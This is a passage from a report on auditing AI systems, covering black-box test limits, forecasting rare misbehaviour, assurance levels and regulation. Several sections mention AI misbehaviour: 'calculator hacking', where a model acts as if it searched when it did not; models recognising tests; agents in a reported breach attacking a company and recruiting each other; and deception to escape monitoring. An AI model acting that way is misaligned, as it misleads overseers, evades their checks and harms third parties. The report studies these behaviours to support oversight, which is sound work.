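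If a company refuses without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records. For the chatbot, that could mean treating an ability as present until the company provides the access needed to rule it out.

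## Using test results to judge future risk

An audit describes a system as it was during the test, but its readers mostly want to know what will happen later. The word "prospective" covers three quite different questions about the future, and black-box tests are much more useful for answering some of them than others.

### Three meanings of "prospective"

A retrospective audit examines what a system has already done. The chatbot's auditor instead carries out what Cen and Alur call a prospective audit, submitting invented CVs a week before launch. The auditor learns how the chatbot scores those CVs, but not how often employers will submit similar ones or what will happen to real applicants.

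| Question about the future | In the hiring example | What black-box tests contribute |
|---|---|---|
| How does the system respond to a hypothetical input? | Does it score a woman's CV lower than an identical one from a man? | A direct answer for the version tested |
| How will it behave across millions of real uses? | What share of real CVs will it score unfairly this year? | An estimate, if the test prompts resemble real ones |
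| What harm will follow? | How many women will lose interviews, once employers, regulators and later versions have changed what happens? | Some of the numbers in the calculation |

Cen and Alur call black-box audits prospective in the sense given in the top row. Wisakanto and colleagues' criticism of weak prospective analysis mainly concerns the bottom row.

*Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (Pinacho-Davidson, 2026) similarly separates severity from operational risk. Severity is a property of the model's behaviour, such as its capacity to manipulate people, and black-box tests can measure it before anyone knows how customers will use the model. Operational risk arises when that behaviour is combined with particular users, institutions and sensitive information. The paper therefore recommends a second evaluation that covers who uses the application and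 under what rules.

### A test shows the least a model can do

An auditor who sees a model break into a simulated network knows that it can do so. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the auditor may have used the wrong prompts or tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds.

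The main example is CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. Another project, Naptime, then gave the same model new scaffolding (software that supplies tools and organises the model's work). With it, the model exploited 71% of those flaws on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

In symbols, let *c*(*s*) be the model's score with set-up *s*, which covers the prompts, tools, time limit and any fine-tuning. If the auditor tries the set-ups in *A*, and people will later be able to use those in a larger set *B*, then

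max over *s* in *A* of *c*(*s*) ≤ max over *s* in *B* of *c*(*s*)

An audit reports a lower bound on the harm that future misuse of a system could cause. The gap between that bound and the worst possible harm can widen after the audit, even if nobody changes the model's weights. For example, an auditor might test a chatbot in March, when it can only write text. In June the company connects it to email, and in September it lets customers fine-tune it. The March result is still a valid lower bound, but it becomes less useful with each change.

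Auditors can find more of what a model can do by using set-ups that attackers don't have, such as a version of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle for misuse, because the auditor only has to find more than the likely attackers would. They doubt that current evaluations achieve this, particularly when the attackers are governments. Auditors also lose this advantage if someone steals the weights. The standard is higher for a model acting on its own, since it might use abilities that no human evaluator elicited.

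Barnett and Thiergart are right that failing to elicit an ability from a model doesn't prove the ability is absent, but some failures are stronger evidence than others. If specialists with fine-tuning access still fail after a month, the model is more likely to lack the ability than if a generalist with an ordinary account fails after an afternoon.

#### Warning signs in earlier models

Predicting what a later model will be able to do is harder, because nobody can test it yet. Developers' safety policies often rely on precursors, which are weaker abilities that should appear before a dangerous one. For example, a developer might expect models to be able to exploit known software flaws before they can run a whole cyberattack alone, and tighten security once a model can exploit those flaws.

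*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions behind using tests for precursor abilities to judge future risk. The dangerous ability must depend on the precursor, and the tests must be good enough to reveal the precursor. The precursor must also appear long enough before the dangerous ability for someone to notice and act. Evaluators have to track everything that improves models, including better algorithms and more computing power. Barnett and Thiergart think several of these assumptions can't currently be justified, and that regulators could require development to stop when a developer fails to justify them.

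The time between a precursor ability and the dangerous ability that follows it depends on the pace of development. If the gap is six months and the auditor tests every three months, the auditor gets at least three months' warning. If development becomes twice as fast, the gap shrinks to three months, and in the worst case the auditor gets no warning.

### Forecasting rare replies from a small sample

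Black-box evidence is more useful for predicting how often a known behaviour will occur. Prediction is still difficult because an auditor may test a thousand prompts on a chatbot that will receive billions. If no test produces a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but it ignores how close each prompt came to causing one.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the near misses. Their method has four steps:

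1. Draw a sample of prompts from the same source as the prompts expected in real use.
2. Estimate each prompt's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour.
3. Convert each probability into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), and take the ten highest scores.
4. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of how rare they are, and extend it to a larger number of prompts.

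The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and other rare values. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, and the line is *ψ* = *α* + *β* ln *n*, then

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *e*^(−*α*) × *n*^(−*β*)

If the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a scam message, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance, the left side of the formula has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a 0.2% chance, and the worst in 100,000 a 1.7% chance. An auditor who sent each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

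Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for up to 90,000 prompts, and for up to 500,000 in one experiment. The table converts their average errors into multiples, so a twofold error means the forecast was double or half the true value.

| Quantity forecast | Typical error | Typical error of a simpler statistical forecast |
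|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst prompt | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a set level | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure, forecast from 1,000 prompts | 20-fold | 300-fold |

The method is clearly better than the simpler forecast, but a 50-fold error could still change a decision about release. When it used 900 prompts to forecast the results for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual results. It underestimated the worst prompt's failure probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler forecast, which is useful for safety because underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

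Most of these experiments used the model's output probabilities, which a black-box auditor can't see. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues estimated elicitation probabilities from repeated replies alone, and their estimates for the worst prompt were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. An auditor could do this with 100 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, which would cost $1,000 at a cent per reply. But 100 replies can't reliably distinguish a one-in-10,000 chance from zero, so this method works best when some prompts already fail fairly often.

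The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as real ones, but fraudsters don't draw prompts at random. If one of them posts a working prompt on a forum, thousands of others may copy it, making the worst prompt in 100,000 one of the most common. Jones and colleagues did not test this kind of change. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts but have not checked it at that scale.

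#### What deeper access adds

Repeated attempts can also change how safe a model looks. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they gave only their most likely reply, so an audit with one reply per prompt would have rated them equally safe. After 10,000 attempts per request, Llama had given at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

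To avoid collecting so many replies, Angell and colleagues adjust the model's activations to make a less safe copy, which produces harmful replies more often. They then weight each reply by how likely the original model was to give it. If *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the chances of reply *x* from the original and the copy, and *h*(*x*) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* replies is

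(1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling. About 500 are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, but it requires white-box access. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording could change the probability for a request by several orders of magnitude. Even a precise estimate for one wording therefore poorly predicts what users will encounter.

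### Replaying real conversations before release

The simplest way to get realistic test prompts is to take them from real users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Its researchers take anonymised conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then measures how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appear in the replies. The researchers use these rates to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release, then check the forecast by measuring the same behaviours in real use.

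One study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models and tested a method for forecasting how often a model will misbehave. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. In the categories that OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts also covers, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on those prompts. Forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

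The forecast for GPT-5.4 did not beat the assumption that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it was in the previous model. That assumption was hard to beat because many of the rates had barely changed. The method did better for misbehaviours whose rates changed, which are the ones an auditor most needs to know about.

The largest error in Williams and colleagues' forecasts concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated product and the real one, and estimate that without those differences their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

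According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company now simulates deployment alongside its other pre-release checks. Using real conversations also makes models less likely to recognise that they are being tested. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to 5.38%.

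#### A version for outsiders

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. Predictions from the public data correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

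Replaying recorded conversations may be the best available way for an auditor who can query a chatbot before release to forecast everyday misbehaviour. Replaying 100,000 conversations would cost $1,000 at a cent per reply, plus grading. The grader could work without the model's private reasoning. Hiding that reasoning raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference was not statistically significant.

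Replaying old conversations is much weaker for predicting catastrophes. If a disastrous failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 90% chance of missing it. Old conversations also provide little evidence about how a chatbot will use new tools. For example, replaying conversations with a text-only chatbot can't show how it will handle payments, because nobody asked it to make any.

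Barnett and Thiergart noted in 2024 that evaluators had no track record of forecasting what future models could do. Williams and colleagues have started to build one for model behaviour, though only for fairly common misbehaviour by similar models. Auditors can also update their estimates after a model's release. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes comparing a model's replies to the same prompts over time, which needs only black-box access. It also proposes using logs of real conversations to improve the next round of tests.

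### Following the path from behaviour to harm

Risk pathway modelling uses a forecast of how often the chatbot writes scam messages to forecast how much money people will lose, by listing the steps in between and estimating each one.

Engineers have long assessed the risk of nuclear power stations by dividing a plant into pumps, valves and other parts, estimating how often each part fails, and calculating the chance that a series of failures damages the reactor core. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that this method doesn't transfer directly to AI, because a neural network has no comparable set of parts with known failure rates and an AI system may fail in ways that analysts didn't include.

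In one approach, assessors divide a complicated scenario into smaller steps, gather evidence on each, choose broad bands for likelihood and severity, and record their reasons. For instance, an assessor who thinks an AI system could gain access to confidential files would use theory to identify possible routes and testing to find out which ones work. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card covering all the risks assessed.

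Here is an invented example, in which criminals use the chatbot to attack hospital computer networks.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate | High ÷ low | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | Usage logs and police reports |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 1% | 10% | 10 | Black-box tests |
| Share of those in which the attack succeeds | 10% | 30% | 3 | Tests on a simulated network |
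| Share of successful attacks that harm patients | 1% | 10% | 10 | Hospital records and emergency exercises |

Multiplying each column gives the expected number of harmful events per year:

10 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 3

The estimate therefore runs from one event in 10,000 years to three events a year, a 30,000-fold range. Queries can narrow the estimates for the two middle steps, which account for a 30-fold spread. The number of attempts and the share of successful attacks that harm patients account for the remaining 1,000-fold spread.

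After a certain point, the auditor would learn more about this risk from a week with the company's logs than from another million queries. If further testing put the two middle steps at exactly 3% and 20%, the estimate would still range from 0.0006 to 0.6 events a year. If the auditor instead learned from logs and hospital records that there are 100 attempts a year and that 3% of successful attacks harm patients, the range would narrow to between 0.003 and 0.09 without any more testing.

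The full range also somewhat overstates the auditor's uncertainty, because the four steps are unlikely to all be at their lowest values or all at their highest. If the steps are independent and every order of magnitude within each range is equally likely, about 90% of the results fall between roughly 0.001 and 0.3. But the steps may not be independent, since news that the safeguards are weak would probably attract more attempts.

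The calculation counts all the attacks in which criminals use the chatbot, including some that would have happened anyway. If half of them would have succeeded without it, the chatbot is responsible for only half the total. The calculation also applies to only one version of the chatbot. If criminals got a copy with no safeguards, the figure for the second step would rise to 100% and the range would become 0.01 to 30 events a year.

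A risk model can help with some decisions even when it is unclear how often criminals will try to misuse a chatbot. A filter that cuts the share of attempts that get through by 90% also cuts the expected number of harmful events by 90%, whether there are 10 attempts a year or 1,000. This assumes that the criminals don't respond by making more attempts or switching to another chatbot.

### How far to trust such an estimate

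Wisakanto and colleagues concede that their method is subjective and can be expensive. In the hospital example, if the company must keep the risk below 0.01 events a year, the same chatbot could pass if the company assumes 10 attempts and fail if it assumes 1,000.

The company can correct these estimates from experience only very slowly. The chance of a decade without an event is about 90% if the true rate is 0.01 events a year, and 99.9% if it is 0.0001. Ten years without an event would therefore be very weak evidence about which estimate was right, and the company would have replaced the chatbot long before then.

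The individual steps in a forecast are easier to check than the final figure. A company can compare the forecast number of attempts with its logs every month, and an auditor can regularly retest the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. If an assessor's forecasts of these steps are repeatedly wrong by a factor of 50, readers have good reason not to trust the final figure.

The cost depends on how many pathways the assessor models. Forty threat models with four steps each need 160 estimates. At two days of expert time per estimate and $800 a day, the total is $256,000, about a tenth of the cost of the broad text-only audit priced earlier. A large developer could afford that, but the figure excludes any new studies, and someone would need to revise many of the estimates whenever the chatbot gained a new tool.

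A company that releases a chatbot is already assuming that the risk is acceptable, so refusing to estimate the risk doesn't remove the subjectivity. Written estimates at least let other people challenge the assumptions. But they can seem more precise than they are, so a single figure for the hospital risk, such as the midpoint of about 0.02 events a year, would be misleading without its range.

### What METR learned from Anthropic's internal data

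The warning-sign approach depends on the pace of development, which outsiders can judge only partly from released models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to do the work, which took about 11 weeks. METR doesn't accept payment, but AI companies have given it model access and computing credits.

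METR's team reviewed the performance of released and unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

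A black-box auditor could have noticed some of this acceleration by plotting the scores of released models against their release dates. But the plot would leave out unreleased models and wouldn't show why progress sped up. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The cause matters for a forecast because, if AI is helping, each new model might speed up work on the next one.

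The estimate remained imprecise even with internal data. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. In the earlier example, the six-month gap between a precursor and a dangerous ability would shrink to about five and a half months at the lowest estimate and two months at the highest. An auditor who tests every three months would always get a warning if the gap were five and a half months, but could get none if it were two.

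The type of internal evidence also matters. METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of how employees used the models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions.

Readers can't fully check the November assessment either. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. Outsiders can see how much is missing, but they must trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence.

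METR's access revealed something that queries could not. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. In the unredacted version, the company considered more than twofold plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

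### Did earlier outside tests predict the Hugging Face breach?

The Hugging Face breach is a useful test case for forecasts. Anticipating it would have required predicting that OpenAI's agents were able to attack a real company, that they would choose to, and that their environment would allow it.

Chan and Huamani report that METR had been evaluating models for OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies for years. Its reviews of two Anthropic reports on sabotage show how hard it is to check judgements of future risk against actual breaches. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, a judgement Anthropic extended to future models within a stated scope. In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally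 represented its evidence clearly.

The breach doesn't contradict these reviews, because they covered another company's models. Even if the models had been the same, it wouldn't contradict Anthropic's argument, which was about actions that contribute to later catastrophes. A model could break into a company without causing a catastrophe. Events could have disproved a more specific forecast, such as an estimate of how many agents per 100,000 would attack an unauthorised target while connected to the internet.

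Tests of hacking skill could have shown that agents were able to break into a company, but not how likely they were to do so without instructions. Measuring that likelihood doesn't require access to the weights. OpenAI built a test for it after the breach, and an outside tester with suitable query access could have run something similar earlier. To that extent, the problem was the choice of threat models rather than black-box access.

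The agents' surroundings would have been much harder to anticipate from outside, because the agents were communicating with each other. Most audits test agents separately and treat the runs as independent. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an attack, and others will join once one has started. An auditor who tests 300 agents separately has a 74% chance of seeing no attack. Among 1,200 agents working together, the chance that at least one starts an attack is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%.

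Replaying earlier work might have helped a little. Williams and colleagues also simulated coding agents inside OpenAI, using about 120,000 records of employees' sessions and a second model to imitate the agents' tools. When the simulation had all the available background information, another model could no longer reliably tell the simulated sessions from real ones. But a simulation that replays each session separately would miss agents recruiting each other. To catch this, an auditor would have to run many agents together, give them a way to communicate, and put a convincing fake company just outside the target they were allowed to attack.

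## Reporting the result and judging someone else's audit

Most people who rely on an audit never see its prompts or transcripts, so they have to judge it by its report. A reader who learns only that a chatbot "passed" can't tell how many threats the auditor tested or whether the company has changed the chatbot since.

### What a report should state

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose the audit card, a standard summary of the details readers need. They used 25 earlier papers to identify six kinds of information for the card and three principles that apply throughout: justify choices, state assumptions and admit limitations. They then scored 20 reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and 2025, on each item, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information.

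| Item | What readers need to know | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | What the findings can't support | 1.30 |
| Scope | Which system and behaviour the auditor tested, and for what purpose | 1.25 |
| Method | How the tests worked and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Justifications | Why the auditor chose these tests and measures | 1.10 |
| Review | Whether anyone checked the work, and how to report errors | 1.10 |
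| Auditor | The auditor's expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | What has to be true for the results to apply outside the test | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | What the auditor could see, and how much time, computing power and money they had | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who chose and paid the auditor, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

Only seven of the 20 reports gave any details of access and resources, and only three gave any about integrity. None stated what would make its findings obsolete, such as further training or a new use for the model.

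All seven reports from outside evaluators scored zero on integrity, even worse than the 13 from developers describing their own models. Staufer and colleagues judged only how much each report disclosed, so a low score doesn't mean the testing was bad. The sample is also small and fairly old. Still, the published summaries of most of the outside tests of 2026 models described earlier omit how long the testers had.

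The chatbot's auditor could use one page to report the necessary details of the text-only audit priced earlier at $95,300, which covers four threat models and three languages.

| Detail | What the auditor might write |
|---|---|
| Threats listed | 60, from the MIT catalogue, the EU Code and users' complaints |
| Threats left out | 56, including weapons, hacking and leaks of personal data, with a reason for each |
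| Threat models tested | Bank scams, medical advice, hiring discrimination and emotional dependence, with pass criteria set beforehand |
| System and dates | Version 4.2, text only, usual safeguards on, 2 to 20 November 2026 |
| Access | An ordinary paid account, with no internal information |
| Time and budget | Three weeks and $95,300 |
| Elicitation effort | Prompts written by hand, with no repeated rewording, fine-tuning or extra tools |
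| Selection and payment | A consumer group chose the auditor and paid for the work |
| Redaction | The company could correct factual errors but couldn't remove findings; the auditor withheld prompts that would help fraudsters |
| Expiry | When the company changes the model, filters or tools, or after six months |

The list of untested threats is probably the most useful row and the easiest to leave out. Without it, readers may assume, for example, that the auditor tested whether the model would help with weapons and found nothing.

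Writing all this down takes time that a small auditor may not have. An interviewee told Staufer and colleagues that evaluators sometimes leave out such details because they are short of time, or because they think the technical results are enough on their own. An audit card also can't prove that its contents are true, but a false statement about who paid for an audit is easier to challenge than leaving the information out.

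### Rewriting "the model is safe"

Suppose the chatbot wrote no usable scam messages in the English part of the test, and the auditor is tempted to conclude that it is safe. The results support a much narrower claim:

> Between 2 and 20 November 2026, version 4.2 of the chatbot received 500 English requests for messages imitating a bank's help desk, five times each, through an ordinary account with the usual safeguards on. It wrote no usable scam messages. If real requests resemble these and the chatbot treats them the same way, it probably complies with fewer than 0.6% of them. The audit did not cover users who keep rewording a refused request, or versions with other tools or safeguards.

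The 0.6% comes from the rule of three (3/500). Each of the 500 prompts counts as one trial because five replies to one prompt aren't independent evidence about other prompts.

The phrase "treats them the same way" covers the possibility that the chatbot recognised the test. An auditor with an ordinary account can't rule that out, and should state the assumption in the main text, not only in an appendix.

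A journalist or a busy official will want a shorter version of the claim. "No scam messages in 500 ordinary requests" is short and accurate. "Resistant to fraud" is too broad, because it also covers determined fraudsters, whom the auditor never imitated.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) as a shorthand for how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels depend on how much the auditor can see, how long the audit lasts, and how much the auditor has to take on trust.

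| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, word probabilities, written reasoning, filters on or off, and a little internal information | Most of what the company says about itself |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to one or more main systems, samples of logs, internal safety documents and interviews with staff | That the samples are representative and the company isn't deceiving them |
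| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring itself works |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Very little, apart from unknown ways to evade the checks |

An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but may miss those that need more skilled elicitation. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one the public uses. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to work even against a company determined to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues suggest it could one day help verify agreements between the United States and China.

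Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of practice in January 2026. Most outside assessments fell below it because they relied on public products and information. The chatbot's auditor also falls below it because they have only an ordinary account. SecureBio's tests of several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards look more like AAL-1. METR's 11-week study of research at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, including internal data and staff interviews, but it examined only one question.

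#### Why level 1 for most and level 2 for the leaders?

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers. Auditors can already do it, it costs less than the higher levels, and it gives readers more evidence than a company's self-assessment does.

For the most advanced developers, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal. They suggest this group might include any company that had a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year. Mistakes about these companies' systems could do more harm, which justifies paying for more certainty. AAL-3 and AAL-4 weren't yet feasible, and they estimated that those levels might not be ready until 2027, even with heavy investment.

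AAL-2 also reduces what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company and wrong about the whole. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor tests the company's best-behaved product while a riskier one goes unexamined.
- The company changes a filter, tool or prompt after the test.
- Components that are safe separately become unsafe when the company combines them.
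- The public product is secure, but the servers that store the model's weights aren't.

A black-box auditor could make any of these errors without a single mistake in the testing.

The levels don't measure threat coverage. An AAL-2 audit of cyber-attacks alone could be thorough and still reveal nothing about medical advice. A high level also doesn't mean a good result, since an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor. A label such as "AAL-2 audited" is therefore of little use without the list of threats and the findings.

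### Cost and the supply of auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. They stress that these figures are very uncertain. Some of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits.

An AAL-1 audit adds between 0.3% and 1.2% to the training cost given earlier for a frontier model. Cost is a stronger objection for companies that release many models. Auditing ten releases a year at AAL-1 would cost $3 million to $6 million, and each result could be out of date within weeks. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking faster-changing things more often, so an auditor might review a company's governance once a year but monitor its public product continuously.

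A shortage of auditors may be harder to fix. Suppose each audit needs six people for four months, and ten developers each need two audits a year. That is 480 person-months a year, or 40 people working full time. If each team can cover only one harm area and there are eight areas, the total rises to 320 people. AI companies also want people with the skills these auditors would need, and could pay them more.

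Strict independence rules would further shrink the supply of auditors. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods when people move between AI companies and auditors, accreditation for auditors, and a body to oversee them, modelled on the one that oversees accountants of American public companies. These measures could stop companies from choosing weak auditors, but would probably slow the growth in the number of auditors at first.

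Critics also dispute who counts as independent. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some outside evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Such ties could influence which threats an evaluator thinks worth testing, though they don't make a finding wrong. Only three of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues examined described the auditors' backgrounds.

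### What the rules require

Three sets of rules, two in force and one proposed, treat outside testing quite differently.

| Rule | Outside testing | Scope | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Expected, with two exceptions | Four named systemic risks, and others the developer identifies | Voluntary way to meet legal duties that began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Not required, but large developers must disclose any involvement of outside evaluators | Catastrophic risks | In force since January 2026 |
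| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Annual audits for the developers it covers | Catastrophic risks | Proposed |

The EU Code asks developers to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks. A developer can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if a proper search finds no qualified evaluator. A shortage of auditors could therefore weaken the requirement. Evaluators should normally get the 20 working days and the loosely defined "appropriate" access mentioned earlier. Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying duties in August 2026.

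Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment before releasing a new frontier model, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It can comply by stating that it used none. It may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security, but it must keep the unredacted version for five years and describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. Few audit reports include this much information about what they leave out.

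The FRONTIER Act would go further than California. The bill includes annual third-party audits and a system of licensed verifiers, according to PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker. The office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, one of the bill's sponsors, says requirements would depend on the developer's size and that a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. An earlier draft from the same sponsors also relied on outside audits, and the law firm Mintz (2026) says it would have overridden state laws for three years.

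The bill has moved slowly. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it was introduced on 23 July and referred to House committees. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

PolicyRisk's summary defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, and SB 53 uses a similar threshold. Most everyday harms fall outside it. If fraudsters used the chatbot to take $200 from each of a million people, the $200 million loss would be too small to qualify, even if the law counted it as property damage. An audit could therefore satisfy either American text without testing any of the chatbot auditor's four threats.

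The bill text published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) also defines "critical safety incidents". Its definition includes any loss of control of a frontier model, whereas SB 53 counts only loss of control that causes death or injury, so the bill might have covered the Hugging Face breach. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, unless the deception occurs during a test designed to provoke it. An auditor who finds such deception in a test of this type has found a warning sign, but not an incident of that kind.

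Only two of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues reviewed in 2025 required or recommended that auditors disclose what access they had. One was the EU's, though the reviewers scored a draft of the Code, not the final version.

### Evaluators inside the company or auditors outside it

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to bring evaluators into their companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes an arrangement, announced in September, with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's staff will test models and safeguards and assess alignment, with access similar to an employee's. They can watch a model during training and ask employees why they made particular decisions. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

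The arrangement is much better on access than on independence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. Under Brundage and colleagues' scheme, an AAL-3 auditor can't take payment from the company being audited, so the partnership couldn't qualify for that level however much access Accenture has.

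In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside frontier companies. A legal right of entry would make evaluators less dependent on a company's goodwill, but lawmakers would still have to decide who pays the evaluators and what they may publish.

OpenAI's first arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. They will look at whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect it from the models'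 reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

An auditor with an ordinary account could answer almost none of these questions, but inside access doesn't guarantee answers either. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits on Apollo's access could prevent it from determining whether the models act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. If Apollo finds no problems under those limits, that is weak evidence that there are none.

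| | Evaluators inside the company | Many outside auditors with ordinary accounts |
|---|---|---|
| What they can examine | Training, internal use, records and staff, within agreed limits | The public product |
| Range of threats | Narrow, and usually agreed with the company | Potentially very wide, but with no one coordinating it |
| Independence | Depends on the contract and on who pays | Usually greater, since they need no permission to publish |
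| Who can check the findings | Very few people | Anyone with an account, until the product changes |
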